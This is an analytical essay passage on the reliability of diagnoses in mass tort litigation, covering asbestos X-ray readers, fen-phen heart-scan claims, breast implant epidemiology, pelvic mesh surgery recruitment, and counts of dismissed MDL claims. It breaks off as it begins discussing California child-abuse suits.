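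Afzal Ahmed, a B-reader in West Virginia coal country, was less convinced. He noted that the six panelists disagreed widely about film quality, and he wanted them to re-read films from their own paid work to see whether they had over-read too. Attfield and Petsonk, two scientists at NIOSH, which certifies the readers, replied in the same journal that December with *Proficiency, Procedures, and "B" Readers' Classifications of Radiographs for Pneumoconiosis* (2004). They noted that letters to the journal had criticized the study's design and conclusions, and stressed that no gold standard exists for these readings. Britain's National Coal Board had checked its readers intensively for years, yet consistent differences remained between highly experienced readers. Poor procedures could bias readings in either direction, and some workers with a clear X-ray have serious lung disease.

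These are good reasons not to treat the panel's answer as the truth about each person, but they do not explain how one group of certified readers could find disease in nearly every film and another group in about one in twenty. The study's more serious limit is that it covered only films the lawyers' readers had called positive, so it cannot show how many people those readers turned away. Dave Chervenick, a plaintiffs' lawyer in Pittsburgh, told *Nature* that the readers his firm used found asbestos damage in only about 15 percent of cases.

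The Federalist Society paper describes two earlier checks that had pointed the same way. In one, Carl Rubin, a federal judge in Ohio, appointed his own medical experts to evaluate 65 asbestos plaintiffs, and they found no asbestos-related condition in 42 of them. The result was much less lopsided than the Johns Hopkins figures, since about a third of the plaintiffs did have an asbestos-related condition. It is also more trustworthy because neither side had hired the experts, though 65 cases from a single court are a small sample.

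The other check, published in 1990, concerned 439 tire workers whom plaintiffs' doctors had diagnosed with asbestos-related disease. An independent panel of radiologists found signs consistent with asbestos exposure in 2.5 percent of them, or about 11 people. NIOSH had already studied ordinary tire workers at their union's request. Jankovic and Reger (1989), in *United Rubber Workers' International Union*, gave three B-readers the films of 987 older workers who had volunteered for a health program, without telling the readers the source or purpose. Two films showed minor scarring and 22 showed changes in the lung lining, or 2.4 percent in total. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the rates are nearly the same, so a diagnosis from the plaintiffs' doctors seems to have been almost useless as evidence that a tire worker had been harmed.

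Asbestos disease was much more common in other trades than in tire plants. Welch, Michaels and Zoloth (1994), in *The National Sheet Metal Worker Asbestos Disease Screening Program*, reported on 9,605 sheet metal workers who had entered the trade at least 20 years earlier. The program did not arise from a lawsuit, and 31.1 percent of the workers had asbestos-related changes, mostly in the lining of the lungs alone. Applying an error rate from tire plants to these workers would therefore give badly wrong results.

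X-ray diagnoses of asbestosis also had some value. *Antemortem diagnosis of asbestosis by screening chest radiograph* compared them with lung tissue examined after death. Pathologists confirmed asbestosis in 36.8 percent of 242 people diagnosed by X-ray and found it in 9.7 percent of 31 exposed people who had not been diagnosed. The diagnosis was wrong more often than it was right, but people who had received it were almost four times as likely to have the disease. People who reach autopsy are an unusual group, however.

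### Why it matters who pays for a positive

A reader can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false diagnoses. In an invented example, a company screens 1,000 people, of whom 50 are ill. Its test detects 90 percent of the ill (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of the healthy (its specificity). It will correctly identify 45 of the 50 ill people but also flag 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Only 45 of the 140 positives, or 32 percent, are right, because the healthy so greatly outnumber the ill.

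Now the company sends each negative film to a second reader, and then to a third if necessary, and counts any positive reading as a diagnosis. The chance that three independent readers all miss an ill person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so the company finds almost all 50. But the chance that all three correctly read a healthy person's film as negative is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. The other 27 percent of healthy people, about 257, receive a false diagnosis, so only 16 percent of the 307 positives are correct.

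The two extra readings found 5 more ill people and mislabeled 162 more healthy ones. A company that earns $750 for every positive, the rate one law firm paid in the silica cases, would make $105,000 from the single reading and about $230,000 from all three. Nobody in this example has lied or misread a film on purpose. The payment rewards the company for looking until it finds something and gives it no reason to check a positive. In practice the increase would be smaller, because a shadow that misleads one reader will often mislead the next.

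Requiring two readers to agree has the opposite effect. With the same test, it would produce about 40 true positives and 10 false ones, so roughly four in five positive results would be correct. But it would miss about 10 of the 50 ill people instead of 5. Someone who wants to protect sick claimants might reasonably prefer to follow up a disputed film with a full examination.

The same arithmetic helps in judging the Johns Hopkins study. If an equally good reader reread the 140 films called positive in the single reading, he would call about 50 of them positive, or 36 percent. Honest error can therefore produce a lot of disagreement when a study includes only films already called positive. It could produce a figure as low as 4.5 percent only if almost none of the people were ill, and careful readers would then have called very few films positive in the first place. The number of films the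 lawyers' readers rejected would show whether this happened.

### Diet drugs and a fifth of the heart chamber

Fen-phen was a popular combination of two diet drugs, fenfluramine and phentermine. American Home Products, later called Wyeth, made fenfluramine and a close chemical relative. Both drugs left the market in September 1997 after reports of heart-valve damage. In 1999 the company agreed to a $3.75 billion settlement, and a trust paid people who could show a serious valve problem. The drugs did injure people, and claimants did not have to prove in a trial that the drugs had caused their damage. Payment depended almost entirely on how a cardiologist read an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart.

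Harvey Bartle, the federal judge in Philadelphia who supervised the settlement, described in *In re Diet Drugs* (2002) how cardiologists measure leaks in the mitral valve, which separates the heart's left atrium from the left ventricle. If the valve does not close properly, some blood leaks back into the atrium with each beat. About 90 percent of people have a trace or mild leak, which is harmless. To measure a leak, the cardiologist freezes the moving image of the heart, traces the outlines of the leaking jet and the atrium, and divides the jet's area by the atrium's. Under the settlement, a leak that covered at least 20 percent of the atrium counted as moderate. A claimant with a moderate leak and one of several related conditions could receive between $38,422 and $643,500. A claimant whose leak measured less than 20 percent received nothing unless it later got worse.

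In a hypothetical scan where the atrium measures 20 square centimeters on the screen, a jet must measure at least 4 square centimeters to qualify for payment. A jet of 3.9 square centimeters, or 19.5 percent of the atrium, would not qualify. The jet lasts a fraction of a second, and tracing it slightly too large could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A cardiologist could also measure something that wasn't a leak. When a healthy valve shuts, it pushes a little blood back, and this backflow appears briefly on the scan where a leak would. Blood moving faster than the machine's speed setting, the Nyquist limit, appears in the wrong colors. If the operator sets the limit too low, false jets can appear.

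### The hearing on 78 claims

In the summer of 2002, the trust was about to pay roughly $50 million on 120 claims from two New York law firms, Hariton & D'Angelo and Napoli, Kaiser, Bern. Its expert thought only seven were valid. The trust had first accused the firms of falsifying information, relying mainly on a nurse who had worked for them briefly. It dropped his evidence because it doubted his credibility, and asked the narrower question of whether any reasonable cardiologist could have read the scans as they had been read.

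John Dent, who ran the echocardiography laboratory at the University of Virginia, reviewed the tapes of 85 claimants. He could see the measurements marked on them but not the original doctors' reports, and he gave claimants the benefit of the doubt in close cases. He found no significant leak in 78 of the scans and did not dispute five. The other two were impossible to evaluate. The judge accepted his findings on all 78. The law firms' expert had testified that each reading had a reasonable basis, but he had not retraced the measurements and gave no opinion on whether the claimants had a moderate leak.

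Linda Crouse, an experienced Kansas City cardiologist, had certified 53 of the 78. The firms paid her $1,000 for each of 725 scans. A law firm employee trained her lead technician to make the measurements. Her office then handled 24 or 25 of the firms' clients in a day, at half-hour intervals. Crouse usually spent two or three minutes on an easy scan, and she approved one report seconds after the scan ended. She never met the claimants, and she testified that taking a medical history was "the law firm's duty."

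Crouse found a moderate or worse leak in 60 to 70 percent of the firms' clients. In a 1998 study, she read 600 scans without knowing who had taken the drugs, and found such a leak in only about 5 percent of the drug users. This comparison is unusually good evidence because the same doctor made both sets of readings. People who go to a lawyer may well be sicker than people in a study, which could explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain why Dent did not find the same leak on 53 tapes.

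The other cardiologist, Richard Mueller of New York, worked more slowly and did almost all of his scans himself, but he set the speed limit low and measured false jets. Under a revised agreement, Hariton paid him $500 to fill out a claim form and another $1,500 when the client was paid, or six months after the firm submitted the claim. The firm would submit a form only if it showed a qualifying leak, so most of this fee depended on what he found. Bartle referred the arrangement to New York's disciplinary authorities.

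The judge blocked payment on the 78 claims but let each person try again with a new scan and a different cardiologist. He refused to bar the two firms from the settlement, because that could hurt clients with valid claims.

### What the audits found

The settlement had allowed audits of no more than 15 percent of claims, so the trust had to pay the rest on the word of the claimant's own cardiologist. Bartle lifted the limit for the two firms and the two doctors, and soon ordered an audit of every claim. By then, claims were exceeding forecasts. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit put the expected total at over 75,000, more than twice the forecast. Associated Press' *Drug trust targeted with bogus claims* counted 71,000, which it called more than eight times the forecast, so the two must have used different forecasts. The trust had paid about 2,700 of them an average of $400,000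 each. At that average, 71,000 claims would have cost more than $28 billion, over seven times the fund.

The Vindicator's *Fake claims swamp trust for injuries, lawyers say* reported that Wyeth said it had underestimated the fraud, not the injuries. The company's lawyers accused plaintiffs' firms of running testing "mills." Evidence beyond the 78 claims gave this some support, but part of the dispute was over the settlement's wording. The settlement defined a moderate leak by the jet's area "in any apical view," and some lawyers took this to mean that a single qualifying frame was enough. One of them, the Texas lawyer Kip Petroff, conceded in a December 2000 memo to other lawyers that this method greatly overestimated leaks and that clients it graded as moderate were "mild at best," but he thought the settlement allowed it.

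Gay Patterson, one of his clients, claimed $473,032. Her doctor measured her leak at exactly 20 percent, and a second cardiologist measured 20.57 percent from one frame. The trust's auditor looked at the scan and judged the leak trivial to mild. In *In re Diet Drugs* (Scirica, 2008), the appeals court upheld the denial of her claim because nobody had shown that the frame was typical of the whole scan. Her case is hard to call fraud, because her lawyer was arguing about what the contract required, knowing that doctors outside the settlement would grade such a leak as mild.

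According to Wyeth, 25 of the first 30 audited claims from Petroff's firm failed. That rate may not hold for the rest of his claims, because Wyeth could choose many of the claims for audit and had reason to pick doubtful ones. The auditors also made mistakes. In one case Bartle overruled an auditor and awarded payment. The Third Circuit recorded another case in which a claimant named Lassetter passed her first audit, but the trust denied her claim after a second review. The extra checks also took time, so even patients with badly leaking valves had to wait. In November 2003 the Napoli firm, which had helped create the need for those checks, sued over new procedures at the trust. The firm said they could delay or deny payment to nearly 83,000 users, some with approved claims, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Fen-Phen Again* (2003).

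### How many claims were false

Brickman made the broadest estimate. According to the 2008 abstract that Bexis quoted, he counted 1.5 million people screened over asbestos, silica, diet drugs, breast implants and welding fumes, of whom about a million tested positive. He concluded that some 900,000 of those claims rested on diagnoses of the kind Judge Jack had described as manufactured for money. His earlier article in the Magnolia Tribune, which did not cover welding fumes, put the totals at over one million people screened and 700,000 or more claims.

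Plaintiffs' lawyers and their doctors would not disclose how many of the people they screened tested positive, so Brickman had to estimate the number. *Disparities Between Asbestosis and Silicosis Claims Generated by Litigation Screenings* estimates that they diagnosed asbestosis in 500 to 600 of every 1,000 workers screened. From 80 clinical studies, Brickman calculated that doctors outside litigation would have diagnosed it in 30 to 50 per 1,000. He attributed over $25 billion in payments to the difference, including about $10 billion that went to lawyers.

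The comparison assumes that the workers in the clinical studies had about as much asbestos exposure as those in the screenings. Among the sheet metal workers in Welch's program, up to about 120 in 1,000 had scarring in the lung tissue itself, well above Brickman's range. If the people screened had worked in similar trades, the excess would be smaller, though still very large. Chervenick's figure of 15 percent would reduce it much further, but it describes only one firm and comes from a lawyer with an interest in the answer.

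Brickman also assumed that screenings produced well over 90 percent of the roughly 585,000 nonmalignant claims to the Manville Trust between 1988 and 2006. He relied mainly on a lawyer's letter reporting what the trust's head had told a conference about the trust's latest 200,000 claims. The letter is plausible evidence for the years when those claims were filed, but it only weakly supports his assumption about the whole period.

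The 90 percent rate is the least certain part of the estimate. Brickman told Congress that independent reviews of the screening doctors' work consistently found error rates of 90 percent or more, but his article gives a range of 62 to 97.5 percent. Among a million positives, that would mean 620,000 to 975,000 wrong diagnoses. Those reviews dealt with X-rays, and their results may not hold for breast implants or welding fumes. Even for asbestos, a second reader's disagreement does not show that the first reader was dishonest, and a doctor who skipped every proper step will sometimes diagnose someone who really is ill.

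On asbestos, strong evidence supports him. In a sample of claims against Owens Corning, a maker of insulation, five B-readers had read more than 80 percent of the X-rays. Ray Harron, the radiologist from the silica cases, had read 46 percent by himself. When so few doctors make so many diagnoses, their bad habits affect a large share of all claims. The evidence supports the conclusion that hundreds of thousands of asbestos diagnoses were unreliable, but not a figure as exact as 900,000 for all five litigations.

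## Medical devices: breast implants and pelvic mesh

Some of the women who sued over silicone breast implants had a recognized disease, but it was unclear whether implants could cause such a disease in anyone. The kind of audit used for X-rays and heart scans could not have answered that question, because it tested only whether claimants had the disease their doctors had recorded. Pelvic mesh, a netting that surgeons use to support sagging organs, did injure women. Recruiters persuaded some of the injured women to have another operation, which made their claims worth more.

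### Verdicts before studies

Two Texas surgeons developed the first silicone breast implants in the early 1960s. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained authority over medical devices only in 1976, and it let implants stay on sale without proof that they were safe. Some women later blamed the implants for connective-tissue diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, lupus and scleroderma, in which the immune system usually attacks the body's own joints, skin or organs.

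In 1984 a San Francisco jury found that Dow Corning's breast implants had given Maria Stern an autoimmune disease, and awarded her about $1.7 million. Schleiter (2010) writes in *Silicone Breast Implant Litigation* that Stern's lawyers used internal documents suggesting that the company knew its implants often ruptured and leaked gel. The documents were good evidence of what Dow Corning knew about leaks, but they were not good evidence that leaking gel caused disease.

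Larger awards followed. In December 1991 another San Francisco jury gave Mariann Hopkins $7.34 million for a connective-tissue disease, and The Gray Sheet's *Hopkins v. Dow Corning* records that the award survived every appeal. A year later a Houston jury awarded $25 million to Pamela Johnson, whose symptoms included fatigue, headaches and aching joints. Her side conceded that they amounted to "a bad flu," according to *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants* by the American documentary series Frontline. Johnson's lawyer was John O'Quinn, whose firm later brought the *Alexander* silica case.

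Between the two verdicts, the FDA restricted silicone implants to women having breast reconstruction. Its advisers had found no established link with autoimmune disease, but the manufacturers had not shown that implants were safe. Dow Corning faced 137 lawsuits at the end of 1991, 3,558 a year later and 19,092 by the end of 1994.

According to a Manhattan Institute discussion of *Science on Trial*, the physician Marcia Angell's book about the litigation, there was no good evidence at the time for or against a link between implants and disease. Juries therefore had no established answer to follow. Manufacturers had sold implants for almost thirty years without doing the research that might have shown they were safe, so they had little reason to complain that juries had to guess.

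In the spring of 1994, several breast implant manufacturers agreed to a $4.25 billion settlement. *Top Verdicts and Settlements*, published by Lieff Cabraser, a plaintiffs' firm that helped negotiate the settlement, gives that figure. Payments depended on a woman's medical condition, and she did not have to prove that her implants had caused it. Sam Pointer, the Alabama judge overseeing the federal multidistrict litigation, gave preliminary approval in April. The first of the main studies came out in June.

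About 440,000 women registered for payment. Dow Corning, the largest contributor, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995, and three other manufacturers replaced the settlement with one that paid less.

### What the studies found

The studies measured relative risk, the rate of disease among women with implants divided by the rate among women without them. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. *Risk of connective-tissue diseases and other disorders after breast implantation* (Gabriel, O'Fallon and colleagues) checked the medical records of every woman in one Minnesota county who received an implant between 1964 and 1991, and for each of them, the records of two similar women without implants. *Silicone breast implants and the risk of connective-tissue diseases and symptoms* (Sánchez-Guerrero, Colditz and colleagues, 1995) followed 87,501 nurses for 14 years. Reviewers confirmed each diagnosis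 from medical records, using standard criteria.

*Self-reported Breast Implants and Connective-Tissue Diseases in Female Health Professionals* (Hennekens, Lee and colleagues, 1996) covered far more women, 395,543, but relied on their questionnaire answers. *Risk of connective tissue disease and related disorders* (Nyrén, Yin and colleagues) used Swedish hospital records to compare women who had received implants with women who had undergone breast reduction.

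| Study | Women with implants | Source of diagnoses | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues, 1994 | 749 | Medical records | 1.06 (0.34 to 2.97) |
| Sánchez-Guerrero and colleagues, 1995 | 1,183 | Confirmed from records | 0.6 (0.2 to 2.0) |
| Hennekens and colleagues, 1996 | 10,830 | Women's own reports | 1.24 (1.08 to 1.41) |
| Nyrén and colleagues, 1998 | 7,442 | Checked hospital records | 0.8 (0.5 to 1.4) |

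The Minnesota study is weak evidence on its own. Only five women with implants developed one of the diseases, so its result is compatible with almost a tripling of the risk. Together, the four studies make a large effect very unlikely, but they cannot rule out a small one, especially for the rarest diseases.

The only study that found a clear increase was also the only one that did not check the diagnoses. Hennekens and colleagues thought chance was an unlikely explanation, but warned that women with implants might have over-reported disease or been more likely to take part. The nurses' study supports their caution. It found a relative risk of 0.6 for confirmed disease but 1.5 for self-reported symptoms, although the second figure could be due to chance. Publicity does not explain the difference, because follow-up ended in May 1990, before most of the news coverage.

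The Swedish researchers chose their country partly because publicity and lawsuits might have distorted the results of American studies. They initially found 29 women with implants and a definite connective-tissue disease in the hospital register, against 25.5 expected from national rates. Medical records showed that 12 of the 29 had been ill before the surgery.

Even if implants were harmless, thousands of women with implants would have fallen ill. Among the nurses, 516 of 87,501 developed a definite connective-tissue disease, or about 0.6 percent. At that rate, a hypothetical group of one million women with harmless implants would have about 5,900 new cases over a similar period. Each woman could have an accurate diagnosis and sincerely blame her implants, and auditors would find nothing wrong in her medical files.

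### The court's own scientists

*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), a study for the federal courts' research center, describes how two judges asked neutral scientists to assess the evidence. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones had about 70 cases and appointed four technical advisers. His first cousin, a medical professor, helped him find them. The advisers reported within about four months, and the process cost about $76,000. Three found little support for the plaintiffs' experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, generally accepted the reasoning of the plaintiffs' epidemiologists, but Jones found their testimony unreliable on other grounds.

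In December 1996 Jones excluded the plaintiffs' evidence that implants caused disease. He suspended the ruling to wait for a national panel that Pointer was setting up, and the cases settled. Frontline's chronology wrongly says he dismissed 70 claims.

Pointer had rejected a panel of court-appointed experts in 1994, when a defendant proposed it, because he expected it to be expensive and new research to make its findings outdated. Two years later the plaintiffs' lead lawyers asked for one. They feared that judges around the country would otherwise appoint their own experts and use them to keep the plaintiffs' experts from testifying. This time the defendants objected. Pointer, whose MDL eventually took in about 27,000 cases, appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist to review the published research. He also asked them whether reasonable scientists might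 disagree with their conclusions.

The panel reported in November 1998 that it had found no association between implants and any established connective-tissue disease. The epidemiologist and two colleagues later published a pooled analysis of 20 studies, with a relative risk of 0.80 for all the definite diseases combined (95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 1.04). CBS News reported that the panel thought Sjögren's syndrome, which causes unusual dryness of the mouth, might be linked to implants, but its symptoms are common in any group of people.

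Critics objected that the pooled analysis left out the large questionnaire study. *Two hundreds cases of ASIA syndrome following silicone implants*, a report on patients who blamed their implants, argues that including those 10,830 women would have made the increase statistically significant. That may be right, but it would also have added thousands of diagnoses that nobody had checked. The report's more serious objection is that the analysis covered well-defined diseases, while many women had a looser collection of symptoms. The panel's rheumatologist had considered such complaints and found nothing about them distinctive to women with implants.

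The plaintiffs also attacked a panel member who had asked one of the defendants to help fund a conference on an unrelated subject. Pointer refused to disqualify the scientist but let the plaintiffs' lawyers cross-examine at length about the request. An independent committee of the Institute of Medicine reached a similar conclusion to the panel's in 1999, so the panel's conclusion does not depend on that member.

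The panel took more than three years and cost almost $1 million, and the parties paid over $1 million more for lawyers to represent the scientists. Hooper and colleagues report that claims of systemic disease, meaning illness beyond the breast, then dropped out of the settlement process, and average payments fell. In January 1999, after a judge excluded the panel's report, a jury in Washington, D.C., awarded $10 million to a woman who blamed her implants for scleroderma. The judge later overturned the verdict because no reliable science supported it.

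### Ruptures and later doubts

The claims that implants had ruptured, hardened or scarred the breast still remained. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999), by a committee of 13 scientists, accepted that implants could cause these local injuries. According to Schleiter, the committee also stressed that implants would eventually rupture and need surgical removal. Two New York judges had already separated the local claims from the disease claims because they thought women could probably win only on the local ones.

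In July 1998, four months before the panel reported, Dow Corning agreed to a $3.2 billion settlement that also paid separately for implant problems and disease. Women could receive $20,000 for a rupture, $5,000 for removal surgery and between $10,000 and $250,000 for a disease. By then, manufacturers were winning about 80 percent of their cases, and more than 20 studies had failed to support a link between implants and disease. But Dow Corning could not leave bankruptcy without resolving the claims. Because hundreds of thousands of women had registered before the evidence arrived, it could reduce the amount the company had to pay but not eliminate it.

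The theory had also spread to other products. *Individual Characteristics of Mass Torts Congregations*, a survey published by the U.S. Courts, notes that early suits over Norplant, a contraceptive in silicone-coated rods, alleged the same autoimmune reactions. Those claims faded when experts concluded that the small amount of silicone was unrelated to the injuries.

Researchers still disagree about whether breast implants can cause illness. The review *Breast Implant-Associated Immunological Disorders* describes a comparison of 24,652 women with implants and 98,604 without, in which those with implants were 1.45 times as likely to have an autoimmune or rheumatic diagnosis. The study was cross-sectional, so it was poor at showing whether the illness or the implant came first, and the Swedish records show how much that can matter. Doctors also now use "breast implant illness" for symptoms such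 as fatigue and joint pain. Ferreira, Barros and Marques (2025), in *Breast Implant Illness*, call it a controversial condition with unclear mechanisms. The 1990s research is strong evidence against a large risk of the classic diseases, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that some women react badly to silicone.

### Pelvic mesh and its injuries

When the muscles that support the pelvic organs weaken, the organs can sag into the vagina, a condition called prolapse. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), 7 to 19 percent of American women have surgery for it during their lives, and repairs that use a woman's own tissue often fail. Manufacturers promoted mesh as a stronger repair. Public Justice (2017), a group that supports plaintiffs, says the mesh reached the market without human trials because the FDA treated it as similar to an earlier product.

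Mesh can erode through tissue, perforate organs and cause infection or lasting pain. WBUR's *Surgery Under Scrutiny* (2011) describes six women who traveled to Maryland to testify before FDA advisers. They counted 45 procedures between them to repair the damage. The FDA stopped sales of mesh for prolapse in 2019, according to Medical Brief.

Surgeons can remove the mesh, but the operation is difficult. *Mesh Litigation Conspiracy Alleged* (Today's General Counsel, 2018) notes that up to 15 percent of women have problems with the implant and that doctors do not always recommend removal even then.

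### Why removal raised the price of a claim

The federal mesh cases became an MDL in West Virginia in February 2012. In June 2013 one manufacturer announced a settlement that paid more to women whose mesh had been removed than to women who still had it, and other manufacturers made similar agreements. Removal was a reasonable sign of a serious injury because few women would choose the surgery without a strong reason, but it stopped being reliable once recruiters could arrange and finance the operation.

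Suppose, with invented figures, that a claim is worth $60,000 without removal surgery and $120,000 with it, and that the lawyer takes a third. Without surgery, the woman keeps $40,000 and the lawyer earns $20,000. If she borrows $30,000 for the operation and owes $45,000 with interest when the case settles, she keeps $35,000, which is $5,000 less than if she had avoided a risky operation. The lawyer earns $40,000, the lender makes $15,000 in interest, and the surgeon is paid.

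In April 2018 The New York Times published an investigation of this business, and McSherry (2018) reprinted it in the blog post *Lawsuits surrounding mesh implants have turned into a lucrative niche for lawyers*. The investigation opens with Jerri Plummer, a 49-year-old mother in Arkansas. A stranger who gave her name only as Yolanda phoned to warn that Plummer's mesh was defective and that she might die if she didn't have it removed quickly.

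Lenders and lawyers denied wrongdoing, and several pointed to the surgeons. In replies that Advisory Board (2018) collected, the lawyer for the lender Law Cash said the company did not substitute its judgment for a doctor's. The former head of another lender, MedStar Funding, asked why a surgeon would risk his license on an unnecessary operation. The silica screeners had similarly relied on one another.

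American Medical Systems, a mesh manufacturer, alleged a scheme in 2013, and Reuters examined the lenders in 2015, both before the Times reported the allegations. The manufacturer had an obvious interest in discrediting the claims. Mesh Medical Device News Desk's *Court Imposes Sanctions on AMS for its Pursuit of Dr. Walker* (2016) reported that a court penalized the company for pursuing Christopher Walker, a Florida surgeon, too aggressively. Less than three years later, federal prosecutors charged Walker.

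### The prosecution

The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America against Wesley Blake Barber and Christopher Walker* (2019), described four steps. First, recruiters identified women with mesh and phoned them. Barber's companies and others then exaggerated the danger, implied that the women had to travel to chosen surgeons, and misled them about whether their health insurance would cover the surgery. Next, funding companies lent money for the surgery at what prosecutors called exorbitant interest, or bought the medical debt. Some women owed the bill even if they never received a settlement. Finally, the women traveled, often hundreds of miles, to a surgeon who had barely consulted with them.

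Walker secretly paid for the referrals. One check for $16,000 covered four women, an average of $4,000 each. A lender also had reason to prefer women who didn't use their insurance, because it earned nothing when an insurer paid for the operation.

Both men pleaded guilty in September 2021. Walker faced up to ten years in prison and Barber up to five, and Barber agreed to forfeit about $1.1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Patient Recruiter and Physician Plead Guilty in Bribery and Kickback Scheme* (2021). Judge Raymond Dearie sentenced Walker to time served and two years of supervised release, with 500 hours of community service. Walker also had to give up $866,000 in profits and pay a $50,000 fine, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a site for mesh patients that had once run his advertisements.

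The convictions established less than the indictment alleged. Walker admitted paying for patients, and the court dismissed the other counts against him, including the charges that he had helped deceive patients. His lawyer said that every operation was medically necessary and that prosecutors had never offered evidence to the contrary. The indictment did not state whether any particular woman needed the surgery. Some probably did, and few surgeons specialized in removing mesh. But the American Urogynecologic Society (AUGS) called the recruitment predatory and the need for the operations questionable.

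### Treatment shaped by a lawsuit

Removal surgery changes the patient's body, unlike a false X-ray reading, which another doctor can check against the same film. An auditor will find records of a real implant, a real operation and perhaps real complications from the operation, with no paperwork missing. To learn whether the lawsuit influenced the surgery, the auditor would need to know what the patient's own doctor had advised before a recruiter called, who chose the surgeon and who paid.

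Some doctors in the implant litigation also treated patients whom lawyers had sent. Schleiter, drawing on a 1995 New York Times report, describes one doctor who saw more than 4,700 women with implants. Lawyers had referred over 90 percent of them, and he concluded that silicone had harmed 93 percent. Other doctors gave such patients the cancer drug Cytoxan or filtered their blood. These treatments could cost $40,000 and have serious side effects.

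Psychological injuries could change in a similar way, though this is an inference from the device cases and neither litigation tested it. A lawyer might send a client to a psychiatrist who diagnoses trauma and prescribes medication, and the diagnosis might then shape how the client understands what happened. Repeating the story to lawyers and therapists might also change the client's memory of when the symptoms began. This could happen even if the client is honest and needs the treatment. In Sweden, medical records from before the surgery showed that some illnesses could not have come from the implants. For a psychological claim, the nearest equivalent would be notes that a doctor or therapist made before the client first spoke to a lawyer.

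## Counts of unsupported and paid-for claims

Other doctors could check the asbestos X-rays and the diet-drug heart scans, so those audits gave real error rates, at least for particular doctors and law firms. Nobody has done the same for recent mass torts in general, but defense lawyers often quote a number. *What Defense Litigators Need to Know About the New Federal Rule*, an article by Johnston, Feldon and Halkias on Rule 16.1, which covers MDLs, says that between 30 and 75 percent of claims in some MDLs turn out to be unsupported, and calls this the best available data.

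At the Stanford meeting on MDLs, the moderator said that the usual estimate of unsupported claims, 30 or 40 percent, has "basically no empirical support." Engstrom and colleagues cite Theodore Rave, a law professor at the University of Texas, who knew of no serious study of how common they are. The disagreement is over how many such claims people file, and nobody at the meeting denied that people file them. The quoted percentages come almost entirely from counts of dismissed cases.

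### What the percentages count

Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, collected most of these counts for the committee that drafts the federal rules. The table gives the main figures from its comment, *Clarity on the Two "Rules Problems"* (2024).

| Litigation | Claims | Failed or dismissed | Share | How they ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor bladder sling | 850 | 632 | 74% | Agreed dismissals, withdrawals and rulings for the company |
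| Ethicon pelvic mesh | 46,511 | 24,695 | 53% | Missing facts or no recognized injury, according to a hearing witness |
| Zofran (nausea drug) | 751 | about 300 | 40% | Dismissals, reasons not broken down |
| Vioxx (painkiller) | 48,362 | 15,287 | 32% | Did not meet the settlement's basic requirements |
| Cymbalta (antidepressant) | 1,325 | 413 | 31% | Mostly orders for information not answered or not obeyed |
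| Abilify (antipsychotic) | 2,812 | 548 | 19% | Mostly cases not pursued or orders not obeyed |
| Juul e-cigarettes | 7,068 | about 1,240 | 17.5% | Mostly missing fact sheets or lost contact |
| 3M military earplugs | 316,275 | 47,860 | 15% | Mostly unanswered questions, duplicates and other missed orders |

The top of the range matches a single litigation, over the Mentor sling. The two sides agreed to dismiss 458 of its 850 cases, but parties usually close settled cases the same way, so this number does not show how many claims were worthless. Plaintiffs withdrew another 74. The judge ruled against the plaintiff in only 100 cases, or 12 percent, and such a ruling can mean just that someone sued too late. He did write, however, that MDLs produce more filings "of marginal merit."

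The Vioxx figure instead counts the claimants, about a third of the total, who could not or did not show the basic facts that the settlement required. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, whom Engstrom and colleagues quote, said that "a couple thousand" of roughly 45,000 claimants had no medical record of taking the drug. That is about 4 or 5 percent. Both figures can be right, because a person who took Vioxx could still fail another requirement or never finish the paperwork.

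A claimant's failure to respond is even harder to interpret. In 2019, three years after the main settlement in the Cymbalta cases, the court overseeing California's coordinated proceeding dismissed 372 plaintiffs' claims because they had not answered an order for information or had otherwise failed to comply with it. Some who didn't answer may have had nothing to report. Others may have moved, died, given up, or had a lawyer who stopped calling.

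In the earplug litigation, two law firms sometimes filed claims for the same veteran, so some dismissals only removed duplicates. The court also reinstated 1,895 cases that had been put on the list of delinquent plaintiffs by mistake. But about 20,000 of the dismissed claimants had failed to provide basic proof of military service, which a real veteran should be able to get.

Occasionally, a dismissal does reveal an account that could not be true. At least 173 people who sued over Zostavax, a shingles vaccine, said they were persuaded to get it by advertisements that began running years after their shots.

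Lawyers for Civil Justice argues that its counts are too low because many judges never ask for proof and many settlements pay weak claims along with strong ones. A count of dismissals can indeed miss bad claims, as well as include good ones. Several large litigations clearly contained thousands of claims that nobody could support. But the range of 30 to 75 percent is still a poor guide to mass torts as a whole, because three of the eight litigations in the table fall below it and only two are above 50 percent.

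### Injured people who never sue

None of these counts includes people with good claims who never filed them. Victims of childhood sexual abuse, for example, often tell nobody for decades. Sharman's article in a prison law magazine, *L.A. County Begins Making Nearly $5 Billion in Payouts to Survivors*, draws on a 2022 analysis by the Irish researchers Lucy McGill and Rosaleen McElvaney. Victims stayed silent because they blamed themselves, feared what would happen to the abuser, or thought that telling would make things worse. Sharman reports that their mean age when they first told someone was between 40 and 50. The study also covered adolescents, so this figure can describe only the adults in it, and it leaves out people who have still told nobody.

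Until 2020, California generally required people abused as children to sue by the age of 26. If the Irish figures hold even roughly for California, many victims lost the right to sue long before they told anyone. Neither these victims nor the people who made false claims appear in the records, so nobody knows how many there are of either.

### Four billion dollars and no depositions

California's Assembly Bill 218 raised the age limit for suing over childhood sexual abuse to 40 and opened a three-year window for older claims. Thousands of people then sued Los Angeles County over abuse in its juvenile halls, its foster homes and the MacLaren Children's Center, a shelter that closed in 2003. Some claims went back to 1959.

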